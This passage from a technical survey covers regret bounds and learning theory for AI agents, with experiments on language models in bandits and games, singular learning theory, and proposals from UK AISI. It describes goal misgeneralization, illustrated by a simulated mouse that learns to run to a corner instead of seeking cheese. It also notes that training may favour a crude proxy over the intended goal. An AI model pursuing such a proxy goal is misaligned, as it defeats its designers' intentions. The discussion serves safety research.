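Park and colleagues also had language models play repeated games against each other. They used six standard types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 repetitions each, and 100 random games with three or four players. Each player saw only what its own actions would have earned against the others' strategies. The models' regret was sublinear in most games, often lower than that of FTRL and FTPL, and occasionally negative.

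This kind of regret is easier to keep low than the kind in Kosoy's theorems, because it takes the other players' moves as given. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Against this player, an agent that defects for 100 rounds earns 104. Its regret by the formula above is zero, since defecting was the better reply to every move the other player made. But an agent that always cooperated would have earned 300. Regret in the theorems for agents includes that loss of nearly 200, because it compares the agent with the best policy for an environment that reacts to the agent's moves.

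### Where GPT-4 failed

GPT-4 did well on a textbook sequence in which the higher loss alternates between two actions, detecting the pattern and predicting it. Park and colleagues then made the pattern noisier by giving the bad action a random loss between 9 and 10 while the good action's loss gradually fell. In another test, an adversary saw GPT-4's probabilities and assigned a loss of 10 to the action GPT-4 favoured and 0 to the other.

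An agent that commits fully to one action each round loses 1,000 to this adversary over 100 rounds. The two actions' losses add up to 1,000, so always playing the better one would have lost at most 500, and the agent's regret is at least 500. Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) avoids this by splitting its probability between the actions. In both tests, over 20 repetitions, Park and colleagues could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

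One hypothesis for why the models do well elsewhere is that a model that learns to predict people's recorded choices will behave much like FTPL if those choices are noisy responses to past losses. A simple noisy-response model, fitted to GPT-4's choices, predicted them well where GPT-4 had low regret and poorly where it did not. So GPT-4 may be able to act like a low-regret algorithm, but not reliably.

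GPT-4's regret also depended on the format of the history. In a sequence that alternated for a while and then stayed fixed, its regret was very low when it was given every past loss and much higher when it was given only totals. A regret theorem covers an algorithm that handles its inputs in a fixed way, and it is hard to identify such an algorithm in a model whose behaviour depends so much on the prompt.

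### Training networks to have low regret

Park and colleagues also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to reduce regret directly. They drew sequences of losses at random and let the network act on them. If $R_j$ is its regret on sequence $j$, one version of their training objective is the average of

$$\frac{\sum_j h(R_j)\,e^{kR_j}}{\sum_j e^{kR_j}},$$

where $h$ turns regret into a non-negative penalty. The exponential weights emphasize the worst sequences. With $k=5$ and regrets of 1, 2 and 3, the worst sequence gets more than 99% of the weight. The method doesn't need examples of correct actions.

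The trained networks did about as well as FTRL on random losses and had sublinear regret in both of the tests that GPT-4 failed. This fits Park and colleagues' proof that, for the simplest networks of this type, the training objective leads to FTRL. Networks trained on losses with a linear trend outperformed both FTRL and GPT-4 on such losses. In repeated games, however, GPT-4 had lower regret than the trained networks. These results are evidence that trained networks have low regret on tasks like those in training and, to a limited extent, on new loss sequences in the same simple format.

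In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that also works for models that reason in words. They have the model attempt each problem several times, then train it on the attempts with the lowest regret. They report improvements in models up to GPT-4o mini, including on problems with new lengths, numbers of actions and settings. They also trained a very simple transformer on bandits with three arms and 25 rounds, and tested it over 100 rounds.

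That test also shows how hard it is to judge long-run regret from short runs. On the test's fitted measure of how fast regret grew, where lower is better, the network improved from 1.19 to 0.65. The standard algorithm UCB, which picks the arm with the highest plausible payoff, scored 0.44. A greedy rule that always picks the arm with the best average so far scored 0.59, better than both the trained network and Exp3, which scored 0.87. Yet Exp3 has a proven sublinear regret bound, while the greedy rule has linear regret because it sometimes abandons the best arm for good after a few unlucky pulls. Near the end of the test, the trained network was less likely than the greedy rule to have abandoned the best arm, which matters more in the long run but hardly affects regret over 100 rounds.

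### Exploring when only the chosen arm pays

Bandit problems also require exploration. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three fairly small language models on three-armed bandits with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the runs below, the rewards had no noise, so pulling each arm once was enough to find the best. The researchers labelled the arms with either random strings of characters or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, they swapped "Highest" and "Lowest", so the best arm was labelled "Lowest".

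The table shows regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

| Agent | Random labels | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 (ignores labels) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random labels, two of the three models did about as well as UCB1, a standard version of UCB. With misleading labels, all three did worse, two of them drastically. When the problem was about recommending clothes, OLMo chose the worst arm every time. The models also explored much more when the rewards were −25, −50 and −75, even though subtracting 100 from every reward keeps the differences between the arms the same and so changes nothing in the mathematics of bandits. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, but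 the largest effects are far too big to be chance.

The models could be Bayesian and still be misled by the labels. Text in which "Highest" labels the worst option is rare, so an agent with a prior learned from text may reasonably expect the arm with that label to be best. If it is confident enough, it will never try the others. Kosoy's claim that practical algorithms have vanishing regret under some natural prior could be true despite these results, but a user whose problem has misleading labels would still have high regret.

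Earlier models had trouble even without misleading labels. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. They tried many prompts, but only GPT-4 explored adequately, and with only one of them. That prompt included a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results and instructions to reason step by step. GPT-4 needed the summary here, whereas totals had hurt it in Park and colleagues' alternating sequence.

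With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 rarely pressed the best button after the early rounds in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. This problem was harder to see in shorter runs. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4's median reward with the same prompt was higher than UCB's, even though in five of its ten runs it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. In the other five, it had happened to settle on the best button quickly.

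*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to greediness, to a bias towards frequent actions, and to a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (July 2026) still described regret minimization and exploration as unsolved for current language models. Measurements from the same year are more mixed, because current models use evidence much better than they gather it.

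### Using evidence and gathering it

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits regret into a part due to wrong beliefs and a part due to acting badly on those beliefs. Suppose that treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 7 and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 3. Treatment is then worthwhile only if the probability of illness is above 0.7. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected loss is 2.8 from treating and 1.8 from not treating, so treating has a regret of 1. That regret comes from a wrong belief if the model treats because it estimates the probability at 0.75, and from a bad action if it reports 0.6 and treats anyway.

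Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases from which they could work out the correct probability, then asked separately for a probability and for decisions under nine sets of costs. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning effort, had zero regret throughout. With five features, Claude and Gemini had some regret, mostly from wrong beliefs. Part of this may be due to the test, because the regret was lower when Sun and colleagues scored the answers against another reasonable reading of the same data.

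Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made substantial errors in choosing actions, even on the easiest problems. When Sun and colleagues gave it the correct probabilities, it chose the action those probabilities implied only 87% to 90% of the time. With reasoning, it chose that action reliably.

They also trained models on beliefs, on decisions or on both. Training on beliefs alone improved beliefs but not necessarily decisions, and training on decisions alone improved decisions without improving beliefs. So in practice as well as in theory, a system can forecast like a Bayesian without acting with low regret, or act with low regret without forecasting like a Bayesian. The gains carried over to new cost functions and decision problems, though joint training worked well only if the questions had the same format in training and testing. All the tests involved one-off decisions based on data that somebody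 else had collected, so they don't show whether the models would have collected the right data themselves.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then named the biased one. The presses earned nothing, so players didn't have to trade off reward against information. The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button seems most likely to be the biased one, and it succeeds in 67.8% of games.

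The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. To find the cause of each player's losses, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence the player collected. The gap between this rate and 67.8% is the loss from poor sampling, and the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate is the loss from poor inference.

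Extended reasoning reduced the models' inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose its evidence less well than people, and the difference was significant in all but one case. More thinking time would not fix this for at least one open model, since it already used more words on choosing buttons than on the final decision.

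This matters for regret because the theorems for agents depend on exploration. Current models come fairly close to Bayesian inference when they are given the evidence, which supports the claim about forecasting. The support for low regret is weaker, and weakest when an agent has to decide what information to seek.

### Forecasting on rare and new tasks

Training minimizes the average loss, so a network can be nearly perfect on average and still fail badly on a rare task. Li and Teng prove how badly. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess log-loss over the ideal mixture, in bits, and let $w$ be the weight of a task in the training mix. On that task, the total squared error of the network's forecasts is at most about

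$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

For the ideal mixture, $\eta$ is zero, so only the logarithmic term of the bound remains. For a task with a weight of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, the mixture's total error is at most 22. If a network's excess loss is a thousandth of a bit, the bound rises to about 1,170.

A simple example proves that errors can be this large. Suppose one data source always begins with a string that has probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture, then continues with a fixed sequence. A network could match the mixture everywhere except after that string, where it gives even odds for each of the next 1,048 symbols. Each of those forecasts adds at most one bit of loss, but the string appears only about once in a million sequences, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. On that source, though, the network gives even odds for 1,048 symbols that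 someone who knew the source could predict with certainty.

If tasks keep turning up in the same proportions as in training, the expected excess error is of order $\eta$. If some tasks become up to $C$ times more common, the error is at most of order $\log C+C\eta$. A modest shift therefore does little harm, but the error can be arbitrarily large on a task that was almost absent from training, and there is no guarantee for one that was entirely absent. Li and Teng prove what can happen, but they report no experiment that measures how often real networks have such gaps.

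A perfectly trained agent may also be overconfident in an unfamiliar situation. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. People tend to be more cautious when they don't know the odds, as in the urn experiment. The paper modifies the training procedure to make agents sensitive to whether they know the odds, and tests the change on simple decision problems. The need for this change suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such caution.

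### Pursuing the wrong goal on new tasks

An agent can also remain competent in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner has an average regret of 0.001. In mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, it will still run skilfully to the corner, and will usually get nothing. Low average regret in training is therefore not enough to tell this mouse apart from one that looks for cheese.

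*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a remedy in environments that include one called Cheese in the Corner. Instead of minimizing the average regret, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\min_\pi\max_\mu R(\pi,\mu),$$

where $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected regret of $\pi$ in maze $\mu$. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in the one maze in a thousand where the cheese is elsewhere, so it now gets the worst possible score, however rare such mazes are. The paper argues that minimizing this worst-case regret is necessary for anyone who wants to prevent misgeneralization under every possible change in the mix of environments.

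It also finds that maximizing the worst-case reward is not a safe substitute for minimizing the worst-case regret. If walls surround the cheese in even one maze, every mouse gets a reward of zero there. Every mouse then has the same worst-case reward, so training does not favor one that looks for cheese. The regret in that maze is also zero for every mouse, because no policy could have done better, so the worst-case regret depends on the mazes where a better policy exists.

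Minimax regret turns the quantity in the theorems into a training objective, and it addresses the claim about new tasks more directly than the tests on language models do. But the maximum covers only the environments that the training process can generate, so it protects against a change in how common those environments are and not against other environments. Computing regret also requires knowing or estimating how well the best policy would do in each environment, which is easy in a small maze and much harder in most situations where people would want to use a capable agent.

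## What would connect the theorems to trained systems

A regret theorem applies to an algorithm that someone has written down. Since no one has done this for how a trained network learns and chooses, the theorem applies to the network only if someone shows that the network behaves like the algorithm. Researchers can try to extend the theory to trained networks, test its predictions on them, or build systems that satisfy its assumptions from the start.

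### Measuring complexity instead of counting weights

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. If a unit never switches on, for example, its outgoing weights can take any value, so they add nothing to the complexity of what the network has learned. The theory therefore measures complexity by a quantity called the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, instead of the number of weights.

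The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ is defined using the set of weights near a local optimum whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If there are two weights and the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the set is a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight makes no difference, the set is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of $w_1^2w_2^4$, for which $\lambda=1/4$. In a classical statistical model, where every weight matters, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, but in a neural network it is smaller than that. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the data.

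Watanabe's results describe a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over all settings of the weights. After $n$ examples, the probability it gives to a region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where the free energy $F$ is approximately

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

and $L$ is the training loss per example at the region's best weights. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a $\lambda$ of 100, and a more complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a $\lambda$ of 1,000. With 100,000 examples, the complicated solution gains 1,000 from its lower loss but pays about 10,400 for its extra complexity, so nearly all the probability is on the simple one. The balance tips at about 1.26 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, see a danger for alignment here. If the simple solution is a crude version of what the designers wanted, the learner may prefer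 it even though the intended solution fits the data better.

The learning coefficient also determines how well this learner does on new data. For large $n$, its expected log-loss is about $\lambda/n$ above the best achievable. With a $\lambda$ of 1,000 and 50,000 images, that is 0.02 nats. Setting $\lambda$ to half the number of weights in the small Inception network instead gives 16.5 nats, compared with 2.3 for random guessing among ten categories. The formula is a large-sample approximation, not a bound, and it assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

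### Estimates for real networks

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the trained weights $w^*$. They take many small steps that follow the gradient with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the weights near $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss along the way}-\text{loss at }w^*\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the noise in check. The theory recommends $\beta=1/\ln n$. If the loss rises like a bowl in $d$ directions, each direction adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average loss, and the estimate comes to $d/2$, as it should. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

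The method gave accurate values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. These networks have many layers but compute only linear functions, and they are the most realistic networks for which theorists have worked out the true $\lambda$. The true value is unknown for ResNet18, a standard image network, so Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates with one another. On CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

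Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the method to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They also rounded each model's weights more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5 nats. The two measurements should be related, because $\lambda\ln n$ is roughly the number of nats it takes to describe the weights as precisely as $n$ examples justify. Checkpoints with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed finer rounding, and the relation was nearly linear over long stretches of training, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. But both quantities tend to rise during training, so that shared trend may explain part of the agreement. The fits also leave out some checkpoints.

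The Pythia estimates are useful for comparing models, but they can't be used in $\lambda/n$ to predict test loss. The recommended $\beta$ made the estimates unstable, so Urdshals and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30. Random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats per token, and a good model's loss is around 2. Unless the disturbed copies do worse than guessing, the estimate can't exceed about $30 \times 9 = 270$, even for the model with 6.9 billion weights. The true value might be far higher. Urdshals and colleagues list this likely gap between estimated and true values as a main limitation, along with the estimates' sensitivity to settings such as $n\beta$.

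### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Hoogland describes the Bayesian learner as an idealized stand-in for gradient descent. Researchers derive predictions for the stand-in and check them on real networks. But a Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights at once, while gradient descent moves from one setting to a neighbouring one. The online comment *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* gives this difference as a reason to doubt Bayesian explanations of why deep learning generalizes.

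Parity functions show how much Bayesian learning and gradient descent can differ. Suppose each input has 30 bits, and its label tells whether an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1. A Bayesian learner that starts by giving equal weight to all $2^{30}$ subsets can usually identify the right one after a little more than 30 examples. Gradient descent gets almost no information about which subset is right, because a subset that is wrong by a single bit predicts the label no better than a coin flip.

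Bayesian learning and gradient descent also behave differently on random labels. If the last layer's weights are all zero, a network gives each of ten categories a probability of 10%, whatever its other weights are. The $\lambda$ of this solution is therefore at most half the number of weights in the last layer, a small part of the network. By the log-loss inequality, a Bayesian learner trained on enough random labels would forecast close to the correct probability of 10% for every category on new images. Gradient descent memorized the labels, and networks that have memorized their training data are typically confident about new images as well.

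Some evidence suggests that the stand-in is still informative. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. Plateaus in the estimate divided training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned common longer phrases, and then formed a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text. Most of the stages coincided with a change like these, and other training runs divided into similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues call this preliminary evidence and say that the general connection between the Bayesian process and real training is not yet understood.

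Critics object that the theory leaves out the details that determine how networks generalize. Its supporters concede that they can't yet say what distinguishes neural networks from other models with redundant weights. They need that distinction because a theory that applied equally well to models that generalize badly would not explain why networks generalize well.

### Data that shift

The $\lambda/n$ formula assumes that new data resemble the training data. Hoogland's group studies small differences between the two by calculating how fast a property of a model, such as its tendency to comply with attempts at misuse, changes when one kind of data gets slightly more weight. This is a linear approximation, so it works better for a change from 20% to 21% computer code in the data than for situations that training never included. Hoogland hopes that a few more correction terms will be enough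 for larger shifts.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, drops the assumption of a fixed distribution altogether. He considers a Bayesian learner whose prior is uniform over a large box of possible weights, and compares it with any one network in the box, $w^*$. Let $v$ be the fraction of the box whose networks match the log-probabilities of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input. Then over $N$ examples

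$$\text{learner's expected log-loss}\;\le\;\text{that of }w^*+\log_2\frac1v+N\varepsilon.$$

The proof is the same as for Bayesian mixtures, with an integral over weights instead of a sum over hypotheses. If $v$ is $2^{-8{,}000}$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the learner loses at most 9,000 bits more than $w^*$ over a million examples, or 0.009 bits per example. The inputs can come in any order and from any source. If some network in the box recognizes animals both outdoors and indoors, the bound still holds when the photographs switch from one to the other.

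The result is closely related to AIXI's preference for short programs. Suppose every program of exactly 1,000 bits is equally likely. If a program needs only 100 bits, the other 900 can take any values, so there are $2^{900}$ copies of it, with a combined probability of $2^{-100}$. A uniform prior over long programs therefore favours simple ones without an explicit penalty for length. Redundant weights may bias networks towards simple functions in the same way.

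In an earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq hoped to show that Bayesian learning on transformers is equivalent to a version of Solomonoff induction with limited computing time and memory. The finished post leaves this open. He expects that such an inductor can predict about as well as any network it has the resources to simulate. The converse is probably false for arbitrary designs, since even a family of polynomials meets his definition of a network. He had hoped the converse would hold for transformers that reason in steps, but the proof ran into difficulties because it is hard to keep unused weights from interfering with the computation.

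Nobody has measured $v$ for a real network. Requiring agreement on every possible input is much stricter than requiring it on average, so the penalty could be far larger than estimates of $\lambda$ suggest. The bound also covers only forecasts, not choices of action.

Sterkenburg (2026) notes that recent work on deep learning often appeals to Solomonoff induction. The paper traces a basic conflict back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam: a forecaster can't both be computable and learn every computable sequence, because a program could run the forecaster and always output the symbol with the lower predicted probability. Real learners are computable, so any theory of them has to specify which patterns they will miss.

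Kosoy's agenda needs the same information. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, considers her agenda underrated and thinks researchers in the two programmes could learn from each other, especially about inductive biases and Solomonoff-like priors. Some people doubt that safety theory in the tradition of AIXI is a good use of effort compared with automating alignment research. Murfet answers that automated researchers will need well-posed problems, and that Kosoy's may be among the ones they should solve.

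### Regret theorems about trained networks

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) apply singular learning theory to regret by replacing a network's loss with the regret of the policy that its weights produce. They prove that $\lambda$, now calculated from the regret, governs where a form of Bayesian posterior over policies concentrates. Training should then move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. They found such a progression in a gridworld, a small artificial world made of squares, with sharp drops in regret as the estimate of $\lambda$ rose.

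The mouse that runs to the corner instead of looking for the cheese had an average regret of 0.001 in training. Suppose that looking for the cheese has zero regret but a $\lambda$ that is higher by 50, and that the free-energy formula holds with regret in place of loss. The posterior would then favour the corner-seeking mouse for about the first 670,000 training episodes. This predicts which policy training finds but doesn't guarantee that the policy's regret will be low, and so far the evidence for the prediction comes from a gridworld.

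*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) studies a transformer trained on records of agents acting in many environments, labelled with the actions an expert algorithm would have taken. The transformer learns to predict those actions from the history so far. The paper proves something closer to a guarantee: when the transformer acts in a new environment, its regret is at most the expert's regret plus an error term for imperfect imitation. It also shows that transformers can closely approximate several algorithms with good regret bounds, including versions of UCB for bandits and for small Markov decision processes.

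The error term contains the class-size penalty that failed for image classifiers. It grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of transformers. The logarithm grows roughly with the number of weights. At 22 per weight, the figure for 32-bit weights in the finite-class bound, a transformer with a million weights and 100,000 records gives a value of about 15. The theorem then multiplies this by factors that include the length of the task, so the bound is vacuous. A penalty based on description length, as in PAC-Bayes bounds, might repair this.

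Better accounting would still leave several assumptions unproved for real systems. The theorem assumes that training finds the weights that fit the records best, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do. Lin, Bai and Mei construct by hand the weights that make a transformer with a slightly unusual form of attention approximate UCB, and this doesn't show that training would find them. The theorem also requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the training environments, and the records to cover the situations that the trained agent will get into. The error grows as the agent that collected the records differs more from the expert.

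A transformer that imitates an expert algorithm perfectly gets a guarantee no better than the expert's. If the expert is UCRL2, that bound is vacuous for billions of steps. Park and colleagues need no expert because they train on regret directly, but they prove that this leads to a known low-regret algorithm only for the simplest transformers. A language model trained on ordinary text has neither an expert algorithm to imitate nor a regret objective, so neither theorem applies.

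### Two possible experiments

Aryal and colleagues have run a simple infra-Bayesian agent, but nobody seems to have published an implementation of the algorithms that have proven regret bounds, or a test of whether trained networks behave like those algorithms. The two experiments described here illustrate what such tests might look like and are not taken from the literature.

The first is a small version of Kosoy's traffic problem. A town has two roads and 100 drivers. The 40 from the east side always take road 1, while the 60 from the west side split between the roads unpredictably. Each day the agent chooses $g$, the fraction of the time that road 1 has a green light. Each driver on road 1 waits $1-g$ minutes, and each driver on road 2 waits $g$ minutes. The agent sees how many drivers from each side took each road, but it doesn't know the usual totals in advance. Each setting of the lights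 is an arm, and its credal set contains every possible split of the western drivers.

With $g=0.5$, the drivers wait 50 minutes in total whatever they do, and no other setting guarantees less. An agent that adjusts the lights to suit yesterday's traffic can do much worse. Suppose the western drivers always end up on the road with the red light. After a day when road 1 was busier, the agent gives it the green light all day, and the 60 western drivers wait a minute each on road 2. The next day the agent gives road 2 the green light, and all 100 drivers wait on road 1. The average is 80 minutes a day, 30 more than an equal split guarantees. But an equal split isn't best in every town. With 60 eastern drivers and 40 western ones, a permanent green light for road 1 guarantees a total of at most 40 minutes, so the agent has to learn how many drivers come from each side.

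Researchers could train a transformer on thousands of such towns in which the western drivers follow simple patterns, such as a weekly cycle. They would then test it in new towns where the drivers react to the lights, and record the total waiting time above the guaranteed minimum after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 days. They would also run Imprecise UCB, Kosoy's algorithm for such problems, in the same towns. Her theorem predicts that its excess waiting time grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, so it should rise about tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000, compared with a hundredfold if it grew in proportion to time.

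No result could refute the theorem, but a hundredfold rise for the transformer would count against the idea that ordinary training produces agents with low infra-Bayesian regret. If imprecise UCB did worse than an equal split of the green light for every realistic number of days, the theorem would be as uninformative here as the VC bound was for photographs. If the transformer did as well as imprecise UCB in every town, that would also count against the theory's usefulness, because developers could get the same robustness without the theory.

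The second experiment adapts the random-label test to agents. An agent walks through a loop of 20 rooms. Each room has four buttons, one of which opens the next door. In ordinary loops, the right button is always the same colour as the door, while in scrambled loops the experimenters choose it at random for each room. Every room has a unique picture on the wall, so the network controlling the agent can memorize the answers. The experimenters train one copy of the network on 1,000 ordinary loops and another on 1,000 scrambled ones. They show both copies the right buttons during training, since otherwise a failure to explore could look like a failure to learn.

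On a first trip through a new scrambled loop, no agent can average fewer than 30 wrong presses. The right button in each room is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth one the agent tries, so it averages at least 1.5 wrong presses per room. Memorizing all 1,000 training loops takes only 40,000 bits, so a modest network could probably do it. If it did, it would make almost no wrong presses in its training loops but average at least 30 on its first trip through each new one, while the other copy would make almost none in either.

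Both kinds of loop have the same number of states and actions and the same diameter. A regret bound like UCRL2's would therefore be the same for both and couldn't explain why the agent does so well in new ordinary loops. A generalization bound that depends only on the class of policies the network can represent couldn't explain it either. A bound based on a prior could differ between the two, because the colour rule takes a few bits to describe once, while each scrambled loop takes another 40. If the network failed to learn the scrambled loops even when shown the answers, limits on the policies it can represent might be part of the explanation.

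### Building agents that fit the assumptions

Developers could also build agents that satisfy a theorem's assumptions. They could supply an adviser to keep the agent away from traps, reset its environment to the same state after every episode, or restrict it to environments that a tractable hypothesis class can describe. UK AISI has published the last of these as an open problem. It wants guarantees that cover agents able to run on the largest current hardware, not only idealized ones such as Solomonoff inductors. To get them, it is looking for a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent plan optimally in time polynomial in the description length. It suggests two of Kosoy's formal languages for environments as possible starting points and says it knows of no earlier work on the question.

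Such a language would probably have to leave a lot out. Kosoy and Pathak found that small changes to a tractable problem can make efficient learning impossible in the worst case. An agent limited to what the language can express may miss patterns that a deep network would learn, making it less capable and less attractive to a developer with competitors. Resetting the surroundings has a more obvious drawback, because an agent whose work is erased every evening can't complete a long project such as building a house.

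UK AISI points out that training a model continuously while it is in use gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still happen. With an average regret of 0.001 over a million decisions, an agent could make 1,000 mistakes that each have the maximum regret of 1. The institute asks whether similar methods could work on candidate actions before the agent carries them out. If a human adviser needs a minute to check each action, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day requires about 167 hours of checking a day. Using another AI system as the adviser would be faster, but then a trained network would have to satisfy the assumption that the adviser never approves a trap.

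The institute wants to know whether an agent that asks for help only when it is unsure can still have bounded regret. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on one task in 1,000, and handing the 10% of tasks it is least sure of to people prevents nine in ten of these mistakes. The rate of serious mistakes falls to one in 10,000, but they have to do a tenth of the work. The agent may also lose the training examples it most needs. The calculation assumes that the agent can tell which tasks are risky, which is least likely to be true in situations unlike its training. Caution has drawbacks even when it works as intended, as it did for the infra-Bayesian agent in mostly safe worlds.

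Because of these drawbacks, the institute is also pursuing a theory of ordinary training. It funded the work on Pythia models, and it asks whether $\lambda$, measured during training, could predict when a model's capabilities or honesty will change. It wants researchers to list how real training differs from theorists' models, for example in the noise from small batches and the layers that rescale a network's internal signals, and to find out which differences matter. It also asks whether theories of supervised training can be extended to reinforcement learning, where the data change as the policy improves. Without that extension, even a successful theory of training on fixed data would leave out exploration, which an agent's regret depends on.
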